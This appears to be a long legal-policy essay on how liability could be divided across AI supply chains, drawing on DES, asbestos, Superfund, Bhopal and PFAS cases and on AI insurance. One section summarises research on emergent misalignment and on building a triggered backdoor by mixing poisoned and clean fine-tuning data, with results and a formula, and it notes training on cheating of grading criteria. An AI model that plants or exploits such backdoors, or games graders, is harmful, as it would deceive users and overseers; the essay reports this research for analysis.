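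Builders of medical software may know too little about medicine. A student in Widder and Nafus's study was writing software to detect cancer but did not know what the X-ray machine looked like or how it had produced his images. The hospital knows these things. It can also find out how often its pharmacists reject a dose the software recommends, which would be a useful warning to everyone upstream if anyone passed it on. But the hospital does not know in which situations the model tends to fail, and the developer may update the model after the hospital has tested it.

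Reed and colleagues give three reasons why an organization using AI may not know the risks: its suppliers keep what they know confidential, the suppliers do not know themselves, or the danger arises only when several companies' technologies interact. Disclosure works only if a supplier already knows about the danger; otherwise, the supplier has to do more testing. If the danger comes from the interaction, someone has to test the complete system under realistic conditions, and the application developer and the hospital are best placed to do that. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the organization using the system but give its suppliers more duties, according to what each one contributes, knows, controls and can prevent.

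### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they make public. In the December 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover what happens downstream. The downstream indicators include which businesses use the model most, whether the developer reports misuse, and how often it enforces its rules.

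The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues found that training data, computing power, and the use and effects of models were among the topics companies disclosed least about. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the 13 companies share little or no information about the societal impact of their models. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a rule such as OpenAI's restriction on medical use has changed what customers do.

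The drop in 2025 partly reflects stricter indicators, but companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's summary of its index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74 percent the year before.

The index covers only public information, so a large hospital group may learn more under a confidentiality agreement. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. This may mean customers who insist on information can get it, although three companies are not much evidence.

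### Whether companies choose not to know

A company that looks for dangers may find some that it then has to fix. Suppose a developer could spend $1 million a year reviewing how customers use its model. On average, the review would reveal dangers that cost $2 million to fix and would otherwise cause $9 million of harm. If courts held the developer liable only for dangers it knew about, it would pay $3 million to review and fix, but nothing if it skipped the review. If courts also held it liable for dangers that a reasonable review would have revealed, skipping the review would cost it $9 million, so it would do the review.

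Courts in negligence cases generally do consider what a company should have known, and Thompson rejects ignorance as a moral excuse on similar grounds. This weakens the incentive to stay ignorant but does not remove it. A court would have to decide how closely a reasonable developer monitors its customers, with little settled practice to guide it. A company that investigates also creates evidence that can be used against it. OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and the company published that fact. A plaintiff can now argue that OpenAI ignored a warning, but could not make that argument against a developer with no monitoring.

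It is harder to show that companies avoid knowledge for this reason. Cobbe and colleagues observed in 2023 that AI services usually did little or nothing to check who their customers were or what they intended. Companies may skip these checks to avoid responsibility, but skipping them also saves time and money. Some engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed wanted to know more than their employers told them, and one said he would like to be told where his software was used and for what purpose.

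Companies can reply that secrecy protects customers and security, which is largely convincing for cloud companies. A hospital would not want its cloud company to read patients' records, and employees who could inspect a customer's model might be able to steal it. But a cloud company can respect privacy and still check who its largest customers are and estimate how much computing they do. Heim and colleagues think that special hardware could eventually let customers prove facts about their work, such as what kind of data they used, without revealing the rest.

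The security argument for withholding information is weaker for developers. Publishing an unfixed security flaw would help attackers, but a developer can tell its customers about the flaw in confidence, and European law now requires developers to share some information with the companies that build on their models. Security also does not explain everything that developers withhold. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Six developers, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for disclosing information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

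Such details might help competitors, which is a legitimate reason to keep them from the public. IBM discloses nearly everything the index covers, but it has less to lose because its models are not among the most capable. Commercial secrecy is a much weaker reason for not telling a hospital that a model makes mistakes with kidney patients. A developer that knew about these mistakes and kept quiet could hardly argue that the hospital should have discovered them itself.

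## Harm that cannot be traced to one source, in chemicals and in AI

Even if every company in an AI supply chain disclosed everything it knew, people harmed by the product would still have to prove which company had harmed them. Victims of industrial pollution often cannot do this. In 1999, Claude Chopin, who owned an asbestos textile factory in Clermont-Ferrand, France, faced charges of poisoning and murder. He had taken over its management from his father in 1974. *French Travesty of Justice* (Kazan-Allen, 2013) reports that the Paris Court of Appeal dismissed the case in February 2013 because it was impossible to establish that the seven claimants' harmful exposures had occurred while Chopin was in charge. Doubt about dates was enough to end the case at that stage, even though it involved only one factory.

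Prosecutors in Germany have similar trouble with pollution cases. According to EFFACE, a European research project on environmental crime, this is because the evidence is scientifically complex and the division of work in large companies makes it hard to attribute an offense to a particular person.

Courts usually decide causation with the but-for test, which requires a claimant to show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. In an American or English civil case, the claimant must show that this is more likely than not. A worker might inhale the same amount of asbestos at each of four factories and get a cancer caused by dust from one of them. Each factory has a 25 percent chance of being the source, so the worker cannot win against any of the four employers under this test, even though all of them were careless and one certainly caused the disease.

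The families in the river example have a different problem, because the chemists know what each factory discharged. If any nine of the ten factories would have killed the fish, each owner can say that their plant made no difference. American courts can often answer that excuse by asking whether the defendant was a substantial factor in the harm. They have found it harder to handle cases where nobody can identify the source.

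### Dividing the bill by market share

From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors prescribed a synthetic hormone, DES, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. Some of the women's daughters developed a rare cancer in their teens or twenties. About 200 companies had made the drug, and by then few families could find out whose pills a mother had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed one of the daughters, Judith Sindell, to sue without identifying the right company, provided that the companies she sued together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a share of her damages equal to its share of the market unless it could prove it had not made her mother's pills.

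Suppose 1,000 daughters each suffer a loss of $1 million. Company A sold half the pills, B sold 30 percent and C sold 10 percent, and the companies that sold the rest no longer exist. Each daughter collects $500,000 from A, $300,000 from B and $100,000 from C. In every case, at least two of these companies pay for an injury they did not cause. But across all the cases, A pays $500 million, which roughly matches the harm from the 500 or so injuries its pills caused. The California court confirmed in 1988 that each company owes only its own share, so each daughter cannot recover the remaining $100,000.

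New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), requiring a company to pay even if it proved that it had not made the pills a particular mother took. If a company could avoid paying with such proof, it would pay less in total than the harm it had done, though the rule seems unfair in the individual case.

Market share is a good measure of responsibility for DES because every company's pills carried the same risk. Most courts have refused to use it for products that vary in risk. The Ohio Supreme Court rejected it for asbestos in 1987 because some asbestos products are much more dangerous than others, and the Pennsylvania Supreme Court rejected it for lead paint in 1997, partly for the same reason. But the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a version of it for lead pigment in 2005.

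### Asbestos in England

English courts faced the problem of the four factories in *Fairchild v. Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, can appear forty years after someone inhales asbestos, and doctors cannot tell which employer's fibers caused it. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, decided that a worker with this disease had to prove only that an employer had broken its duty and materially increased the risk.

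The Lords had not settled how much each employer owed. Suppose a worker spent ten years with each of four careless employers, only one of which is still in business, and the loss is £200,000. In *Barker v. Corus* (2006), the Lords limited an employer's liability to the share of the risk it had added, which here is a quarter, or £50,000. Parliament overrode that decision within three months, but only for mesothelioma. Under the Compensation Act 2006, the surviving employer owes the full £200,000 and may seek contributions from the other three, which here have nothing. The *Barker* rule still covers other diseases, and the Court of Appeal applied it to lung cancer in 2016.

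The German legal scholar Teubner had argued in *Die unsichtbare "Cupola"* (1995) that any such loosening of proof creates collective liability, whatever lawyers call it. The Cupola was the alleged ruling committee of the Sicilian Mafia. Italian trial courts convicted bosses for belonging to it, without proof of what each had done in a particular murder, and for years a higher court denied that it existed. Teubner thought environmental law was inventing similar groups. A company that pays because it was probably the source is partly paying for what others did, and owes the money because it belongs to the group. He expected free riding and weaker individual incentives, but thought the members might start to manage their risk together.

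Whether incentives weaken depends on how a court sets the shares. In the asbestos example, if each year of exposure adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of disease, forty years create a 4 percent risk and an expected harm of £8,000. If the surviving employer had halved its dust, the risk would have been 3.5 percent and the expected harm £7,000. That employer's expected liability would have fallen from £8,000 to £7,000 under the 2006 Act, and from £2,000 to £1,000 under *Barker*. Either way, it would have saved £1,000, which equals the reduction in expected harm.

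If a court had charged all four employers a quarter each, regardless of how much dust each produced, the saving would have been only £250. So Teubner's warning applies much more to rules that charge companies for belonging to a group than to rules that charge them for the risk they added. It also applies when harm grows faster than exposure, as in the landfill example.

### What Superfund did

The American Superfund law of 1980 can hold more companies liable than either of these rules. Congress passed it after toxic waste from an old dump surfaced in a neighborhood at Love Canal, New York. The law can require four groups to pay for cleaning up a contaminated site: its present owners and operators, those who owned or ran it when the waste arrived, companies that arranged for disposal there, and transporters that chose the site.

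Under the rules described in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *What kind of liability is there for polluters under Superfund?*, liability is strict, so a company that followed industry standards still has to pay. The government only has to show that waste of the same type as the defendant's was at a site with an actual or threatened leak, not that the defendant's own waste leaked. If the harm is indivisible, the government may collect the entire cost from one defendant, but a defendant that can show how to divide the harm pays only for its own part. Moffa (2024) also lists retroactive liability, which means a company can owe money for dumping that was lawful at the time. Retroactive liability could not make anyone more careful in 1960, but it gave companies after 1980 a strong reason to check where their waste was going.

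Superfund's results are mixed. The Environmental Protection Agency has put about 1,800 of the worst sites on its national list since the 1980s and has removed about a quarter of them. Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti found in 2011 that cleanups reduced birth defects among babies born within two kilometers of a site by roughly 20 to 25 percent. However, because one company may have to pay for the whole cleanup, each company has good reason to sue the others and its own insurers. Jan Acton and Lloyd Dixon of the RAND Corporation reported in 1992 that legal and other transaction costs made up 21 percent of what large industrial companies spent on Superfund and 88 percent of what insurers spent. The law also mainly covers cleanup and damage to natural resources, so people who fell ill from the waste have to sue under ordinary tort law and prove causation.

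In 2009, the Supreme Court made it easier for defendants to limit their share. As *Superfund & Tort Common Law* (2018) recounts, a chemical business in Arvin, California, had become insolvent in 1989, and the government sued two railroads that owned part of the land. The trial judge worked out their share by multiplying three fractions. The railroads' land was 19 percent of the site, the business had leased it for 45 percent of the time it operated, and two of the three chemicals that needed cleaning up had spilled there:

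0.19 × 0.45 × 0.67 ≈ 0.06

The judge raised the estimate by 50 percent to allow for error and arrived at 9 percent. The Supreme Court accepted that figure in *Burlington Northern v. United States*, although the calculation assumes that every square foot leaked at the same rate. The government bore much of the rest because the business that had caused most of the damage had no money.

The Court also held that Shell, which had sold chemicals to the business and knew that some of them spilled on delivery, was not liable. It reasoned that a company arranges for disposal only if it intends to dispose of something. Under an AI version of the law, a developer that knows some customers misuse its model, but does not intend the misuse, could make a similar argument.

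### When harmless data combine

Experts in pollution cases usually know which substance did the damage, but a harmful behavior in an AI model may have no obvious connection with anything in its training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone did not cause it.

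In that experiment, somebody who suspected the insecure code could test it by training a model on it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that such a test can miss the danger. They told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only answers that were lists of numbers, so these "poisoned" examples contained no German. The same model, without the German instruction, wrote "clean" lists for users with other names or no name. The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on different mixtures of the two and asked them ordinary questions.

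| Training data | Answers in German when the question mentions Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
| The same 5,000, with as much training as the largest mixture | 0% |
| About 100,000 poisoned lists | At most 4% |
| 30,000 clean lists | 0% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 72% |

Without Michael's name, even the last model always answered in English. The mixture had given it a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a trigger.

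Clarke and colleagues think the explanation lies in what the model can compare. In the poisoned lists, Michael's name and the number task always appear together, so training ties the German mostly to the task, which ordinary conversation does not involve. The clean lists contain the same task without the German, and that leaves the name as the thing to associate with it. Their simple statistical model expresses this as

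L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

where L is the fraction of the trait that the student model shows in ordinary conversation when the trigger is present, nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the pull back toward the original model. With the values the researchers chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3 percent. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to 76 percent. If the added data are unrelated (q = 0), it stays at 3 percent.

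The effect also occurred with more worrying behavior. Clarke and colleagues trained the model on examples of cheating on a task's grading criteria, each with an instruction that invited the cheating. When trained only on these examples and given that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 6.7 percent of the time, compared with 4.3 percent for the untrained model. When four fifths of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7 percent. Under a normal instruction, the rate hardly changed.

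The researchers used small models and data sets built for the purpose, so the experiments do not show how often this happens in commercial training. Enough poisoned data can also be sufficient by itself. One model, Google's Gemma-3-4b, learned the German trait from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone.

### Who caused the backdoor

The result creates a hard case in the hospital example. One contractor sells the fine-tuner 5,000 dosing records from a single clinic. A faulty AI model helped write these records, but nobody notices anything wrong with them. A second contractor sells the fine-tuner 100,000 accurate records from other clinics. The finished system recommends double doses whenever the first clinic's name appears and works correctly otherwise.

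The but-for test doesn't help here because every party meets it. The backdoor required the first contractor's records, the second contractor's records, and the fine-tuner's decision to mix them. Dividing the loss by how much difference each data set made would not help either. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, either kind of data alone produced no German and the two together produced 72 percent, so an even-handed formula would give each half the credit. The second contractor would then owe as much as the first for supplying accurate records.

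Fault is a better guide to who should be liable. The second contractor did nothing wrong and should owe nothing. If the first had introduced the flaw deliberately, it would be easy to hold liable. But if it did so by accident, it may have trained a test model on its own records and found no problem, just as the researchers found none in the first row of the table. That leaves the fine-tuner, the only company that had both data sets. It could have tested the finished system with each clinic's name, or removed the names before mixing the records. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such identifying features but have not tested whether this works.

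The fine-tuner therefore seems the right company to hold responsible, but a court could find it negligent only if a reasonable fine-tuner would have run that test. Few would have known to run it before November 2026. If an accident happened before then, all three companies might have acted reasonably, and the patients might recover nothing. Teubner anticipated this problem in environmental law, where he gave unforeseen interference between separate technologies as one reason that individual causation was breaking down. Strict liability for the fine-tuner would solve the problem, because the fine-tuner owed the patients a working product regardless of what it knew about backdoors.

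### Superfund as a model for AI

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, is more optimistic about such cases. He argues that people make deliberate choices at every stage of machine learning, such as what a model should optimize, which data to select, and where to use the model. In his view, courts can trace those choices and grade each person's responsibility by how specific the intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. Hilbert concludes that the chain from human decisions to an AI system's output can weaken but never breaks.

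This is a persuasive answer to companies that blame the machine, but it helps less with dividing a loss, because Beck's factories also had identifiable managers who made deliberate choices. Hilbert accepts that proving how much each company in a supply chain contributed is difficult, and suggests Superfund as one way to handle this. He describes a rule under which each party owes its own share and must prove otherwise if it disagrees. The EPA describes a harsher rule, under which one party owes everything unless it can show how to divide the harm. In the original hospital case, where the fine-tuner had only $10 million, the families would collect $370 million under Hilbert's rule and the full $600 million under the EPA's.

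The EPA's version would prevent companies from escaping liability by blaming one another, but it needs a limit on who can be held liable. At a waste site, a defendant is liable only if its type of waste is present. The nearest equivalent in AI would be the presence of a company's component in the system, which would make the contractor that sold 100,000 accurate records liable, and possibly the cloud company and the chip maker too. A sensible law would have to cover only companies whose component was defective or that had some control over the danger, but then someone would have to prove the defect or the control, and the law was meant to avoid that problem.

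*Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) uses the same name for a different proposal, modeled on a Vermont law that charges the largest greenhouse gas emitters for the state's climate damage in proportion to their emissions. If cyberattacks increased and a meaningful fraction could be traced to advances in AI, the developers would owe the state part of the cost of recovery. Large companies that adopted AI quickly would help cover the costs of unemployment. Frazier calls fair and accurate apportionment "a big if." States' power to pass the climate laws is also in dispute, and Rothschild (2026) examines their constitutionality.

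Vermont can at least measure emissions, and a ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever released it. DES was also equally harmful whoever made it, but AI models differ in how much harm they enable. For example, attackers might use two models, one with 90 percent of the market and good safeguards, the other with 10 percent and poor ones. The safer model helps with one malicious request in 1,000 and the other with one in ten. If attackers spread a million requests in proportion to market share, the safer model helps with 900 attacks and the other with 10,000. The second developer is responsible for 92 percent of these attacks but would pay only 10 percent of a bill divided by market share. Worse, neither developer could reduce its share by improving its safeguards, only by losing customers. Taking each model's measured failure rate into account when dividing the bill would fix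 this, if regulators could measure the rate reliably.

A proposal in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make leading AI companies share liability so that they have a reason to watch one another. They might set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done, or share alignment technology. This is the collective management that Teubner hoped for, but it also weakens each company's own incentive to take precautions, as he feared. If five developers split every loss equally, the $4 million precaution from the hospital example would save the developer that took it only $1.8 million of the $9 million in harm it prevents. The other four would save $7.2 million between them, so they would gladly pay for the precaution or insist on it. The scheme therefore depends on whether competitors will let one another inspect their most secret work, which they would do only if the shared liability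 alarmed them greatly.

### What logs and retraining can prove

AI has one large advantage over chemicals in such disputes. Nobody can rerun a pregnancy without DES, but a company that has kept its data, settings and starting model can retrain the model without one supplier's contribution and compare the results. Clarke and colleagues' table records an experiment of this kind. AISI similarly replayed its July incident in simulation to try to find out why a model had behaved as it did. Retraining a small model several times is cheap, but retraining one of the largest even once could cost more than the damages in dispute. Results also vary between runs, so a single comparison would prove little.

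Logs can show which system acted, which is often all a victim needs. The Hugging Face break-in was traceable because OpenAI's records matched the victim's. If someone had been running a freely downloadable model on private machines, there might have been no second set of records to compare. Tracing is also harder when the records are in a country whose courts will not order their release. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that cross-border harm is inherent to AI supply chains and that legal scholars have neglected the question of how to attribute it.

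In most AI cases where harm cannot be traced, the reason will therefore be missing records, whereas even perfect employer records would not have let scientists identify which asbestos fiber caused a disease. Dividing liability by market share or creating an industry-wide fund is thus a poor first choice for AI, because it would charge careful developers for the failures of careless ones in many cases where better records could have separated them. A better rule would presume that a company caused the harm if its system was involved and it failed to keep or hand over the relevant logs. The company could avoid the presumption by producing the logs, so it would have a reason to keep them. The European Union's new product liability directive contains similar presumptions. A shared fund would still be useful for attacks that use privately run open models, where neither the victim nor the developer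 had logs.

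## When the company at fault cannot be made to pay

Tracing a harm to one company and proving it at fault helps the victims only if the company can pay. A company that cannot pay the damages a court would award is judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that being judgment-proof also gives a company less reason to be careful, because a company that would lose everything in a large accident would lose no more in a larger one.

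Suppose a fine-tuner worth $1 billion sells a system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company can lose no more than the $1 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year. A $10 million precaution that halved the chance of disaster would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the company only $500,000, so the company would skip it. The companies in the earlier hospital example were careless because they shared the loss, but this company would be careless even with no other company to share it.

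The company would also sell systems it should not sell at all. If the product earns $5 million a year, the owners profit even though the expected harm is twenty times that. Shavell's own example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage.

A negligence rule helps somewhat, because a careful company owes nothing. The fine-tuner would skip an $800,000 precaution under strict liability, where the precaution would save it only $500,000, but take it under negligence, where it would avoid the whole $1 million. Under either rule, it would skip any precaution that costs more than $1 million. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* ranks the two rules the other way when care costs money. One reason is that a company bankrupted by an accident would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway, so under strict liability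 the precaution costs it nothing extra in that case. If the chance of disaster is one in 1,000, however, this lowers the expected cost of the precaution by only a tenth of a percent.

Shavell considered several remedies, including safety regulation, criminal penalties, compulsory insurance and a minimum level of assets. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) pointed out that requiring minimum assets can keep useful small companies out of business. Another remedy is to hold someone richer liable, such as a parent company that controls the one at fault. The victims of the worst industrial accident in history tried to do that.

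### Bhopal

On the night of December 2, 1984, water entered a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India. It set off a reaction that released about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, over the city. The plant's operators had shut down the refrigeration meant to cool the tank, and the equipment for burning off escaping gas was out of service.

Nobody knows how many people died. The Indian government later counted 5,295 deaths for compensation. Amnesty International estimated in 2004 that more than 7,000 people died within days and another 15,000 in the following years. More than half a million people were injured.

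The Bhopal plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited. The American chemical company Union Carbide owned 50.9 percent of its shares, and Indian state institutions and private investors held the rest. A majority stake did not by itself make Union Carbide liable. Union Carbide said that its subsidiary had done the detailed design of the plant and ran it, and that a disgruntled worker had caused the gas leak by sabotaging a tank. The Indian government replied that a multinational company is a single enterprise and that the parent had supplied the basic design.

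In 1985 India's parliament gave the government the sole right to represent the victims of the Bhopal gas leak, and the government sued Union Carbide in New York. In May 1986 Judge John Keenan dismissed the case under a doctrine that lets an American court turn away a dispute that a foreign court is better placed to decide. India had argued that its own courts were too slow for a case of this size. Keenan disagreed, but he made Union Carbide accept the Indian courts' authority as a condition of the dismissal.

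India then sued in Bhopal for about $3 billion. Union Carbide had fought off a takeover and was selling businesses and paying out cash to its shareholders, so little might have remained by the time of a judgment. In November 1986, it agreed to keep $3 billion in assets available. In 1988, a state high court ordering interim payments reasoned that Union Carbide could be liable because it controlled the subsidiary. No court gave a final ruling on that question, because India's Supreme Court approved a settlement in February 1989.

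The two companies paid $470 million, about $45 million of it from the subsidiary. Union Carbide, the parent, covered most of its share with insurance and money it had already set aside, and its stock price rose on the news. The Supreme Court had assumed about 3,000 deaths. The authorities eventually made awards to about 570,000 people, an average of a little over $800 each before interest.

The criminal case took another two decades. Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's chairman, flew to Bhopal after the leak, was arrested and released on bail, and left India. He never returned for trial and died in 2014. In June 2010 a court in Bhopal convicted seven Indian former managers of the subsidiary of causing death by negligence. It sentenced each to two years in prison and a fine of about $2,100, and released them on bail while they appealed.

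Later that year the Indian government asked the Supreme Court to reopen the settlement and award about $1 billion more. Dow Chemical had bought Union Carbide in 2001 and maintained that it had never owned or run the plant. In March 2023 five judges refused the government's request. They held that only fraud could justify reopening the settlement, and they blamed the government for not buying the insurance for victims that the Court had ordered in 1991.

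Union Carbide could have paid much more for Bhopal than it did, so the case only partly illustrates the judgment-proof problem. The company paid several times what its shares in the subsidiary were worth, so operating through a subsidiary did not fully protect it. But that structure gave Union Carbide a serious defense, and the case was delayed for years because it crossed a national border. The defense and the delay made a $470 million settlement more attractive to the Indian government, whose citizens had waited more than four years for compensation.

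An AI developer would find it harder to protect itself with a subsidiary in this way. If the developer trained the model and a local subsidiary sold it, the victims could sue the developer for its own work without proving that it controlled the subsidiary. The developer would be better protected if the subsidiary also fine-tuned and tested the model, much as Union Carbide's subsidiary ran the plant.

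### How DuPont passed its PFAS liabilities to Chemours

A company can also separate itself from a danger after the harm has begun. For decades the American chemical company DuPont used PFOA, one of a family of chemicals called PFAS, to make Teflon in West Virginia. PFOA barely breaks down in nature, and it got into the drinking water of nearby towns. A panel of scientists later found probable links between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer.

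In July 2015, with thousands of lawsuits pending, DuPont spun off its performance chemicals business as Chemours. Chemours took on the environmental liabilities, promised to indemnify DuPont, and borrowed money to pay DuPont a dividend of about $3.9 billion. In a 2019 lawsuit, Chemours complained that DuPont had put the maximum cost of the West Virginia and Ohio injury claims at $128 million. The two companies had settled those claims for $671 million in 2017. A Delaware judge sent the dispute to private arbitration.

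DuPont had meanwhile merged with Dow and split up again, leaving a new DuPont and an agricultural company, Corteva, both of which had taken on some of the old company's obligations. In January 2021, those two companies and Chemours agreed to share up to $4 billion of PFAS costs for as long as 20 years. Chemours would pay half, and the other two would together pay the rest.

| Settlement | Total | Chemours | DuPont | Corteva |
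|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury claims in Ohio and West Virginia, 2017 | $671 million | $335 million | $335 million (the old DuPont) | Did not yet exist |
| Public water systems, 2023 | $1,185 million | $592 million | $400 million | $193 million |
| New Jersey, 2025, over 25 years | $875 million | $438 million | $311 million | $127 million |

The New Jersey settlement also requires the companies to fund cleanup at former DuPont sites.

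DuPont had shifted all of the liability to Chemours on paper. The companies descended from DuPont have still paid about half of the cost, since Chemours's indemnity, like an AI start-up's, was worth only what the company could pay. If Chemours had gone bankrupt, the plaintiffs would have pursued DuPont, and several states were already arguing that the Chemours spin-off was an unlawful attempt to keep assets from creditors.

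Courts can undo such transfers, but creditors usually have to show that the company intended to cheat them or left the new company without enough assets to pay them. Proving this is easier when claims are already pending, as they were in 2015. It would be much harder if an AI developer spun off its riskiest products years before any accident.

### Who could pay for an AI disaster

Large AI developers have far more money than Union Carbide had. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in spring 2026.

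Many fine-tuners are start-ups like the one in the hospital example, which had $10 million. The table below adds a $50 million insurance policy, about the largest that specialist AI insurers sell. The last column is for a hypothetical disaster that kills a million people, with each life valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use to weigh the benefits of safety rules.

| Company at fault | Money available | Share of a $1 billion loss | Share of a $100 billion loss | Share of a $10 trillion loss |
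|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, using its cash | $131 billion | All | All | 1.3% |
| Start-up with the policy | $60 million | 6% | 0.06% | 0.0006% |
| Anonymous publisher of a model | None that victims can reach | None | None | None |

A large developer could therefore pay the damages for most of the disasters that American bills call catastrophic. Its shareholders also stand to lose much more than the company's cash, so the prospect of a $100 billion judgment should make the company careful.

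The first row is generous to Anthropic, however, because others have claims on the same money. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and Fortune reported that an updated filing of November 2 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments of all kinds. In an American bankruptcy, accident victims generally rank equally with other creditors who hold no collateral. If a failed developer had $100 billion left and owed $100 billion to victims and $300 billion to suppliers without collateral, the victims would get $25 billion. Some of those suppliers might be the cloud companies that had helped build the model.

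Anonymous publishers of open-weight models raise a different problem, because courts may be unable to find them. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, proposes to distinguish "judgment-proof" defendants, who cannot pay, from "disappearing" ones, who escape being held liable. Economists had used the two terms as synonyms. The distinction affects the remedy. If courts catch only one careless publisher in ten, charging that one ten times the damage restores the incentive to take care, provided it can pay. Raising the damages has no effect on a company that already could not pay them. Someone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model and uploads the result under a false name may be both impossible to find and unable to pay, so liability will hardly influence that person.

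### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic said in the October filing that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic also believes the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm. It told investors that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

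Companies list every risk they can think of in IPO filings, partly so that shareholders cannot later sue them for silence, so the warnings do not show how likely Anthropic considers a disaster. Its experience with a smaller loss is better evidence of whether insurance would cover one. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. If Anthropic went bankrupt, claims under the uncapped indemnities it disclosed would also compete with those of injured people.

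OpenAI has reportedly bought more insurance than most AI companies can, though still very little for its size. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) says that the sources for that report disagreed about the amount, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. Both companies have reportedly looked into setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. A captive can set money aside for claims, but unless it buys cover from outside insurers, the money is still the developer's own.

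### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Most businesses that use AI are probably insured against AI accidents at the moment, but only because their policies do not mention AI. Insurers have been preparing to change that. Verisk, a company whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, and the one for general liability policies took effect in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) sets out what each removes:

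- The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.
- A narrower one removes only personal and advertising injury.
- The third removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for a company's products and finished work.

The insurer W. R. Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the managers of benefit plans. The exclusion applies to any "actual or alleged" use of AI, so an insurer might refuse a claim merely because the plaintiff asserted that AI was involved.

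More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April, according to CSIS. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents. Approval permits insurers to use the exclusions, but these figures don't show how many have done so. AIG obtained the option but said it had no plans to use it, and the Verisk executive who helped write the exclusions told Insurance Journal he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

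Exclusions for bodily injury would matter most in a catastrophe. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, checked 14 kinds of AI risk against eight types of corporate policy. Cover was available in 13 of the 112 combinations, limited in nine and excluded in the other 90. Bodily injury and physical damage were among the few risks that businesses could still insure, under their general and product liability policies. Two of Verisk's three exclusions would remove that cover.

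A small market for AI insurance is growing in its place. Armilla sells cover of up to $25 million for AI systems that perform badly or give false answers, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. Munich Re pays out if a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that such policies cover $2 million to $50 million, with annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand.

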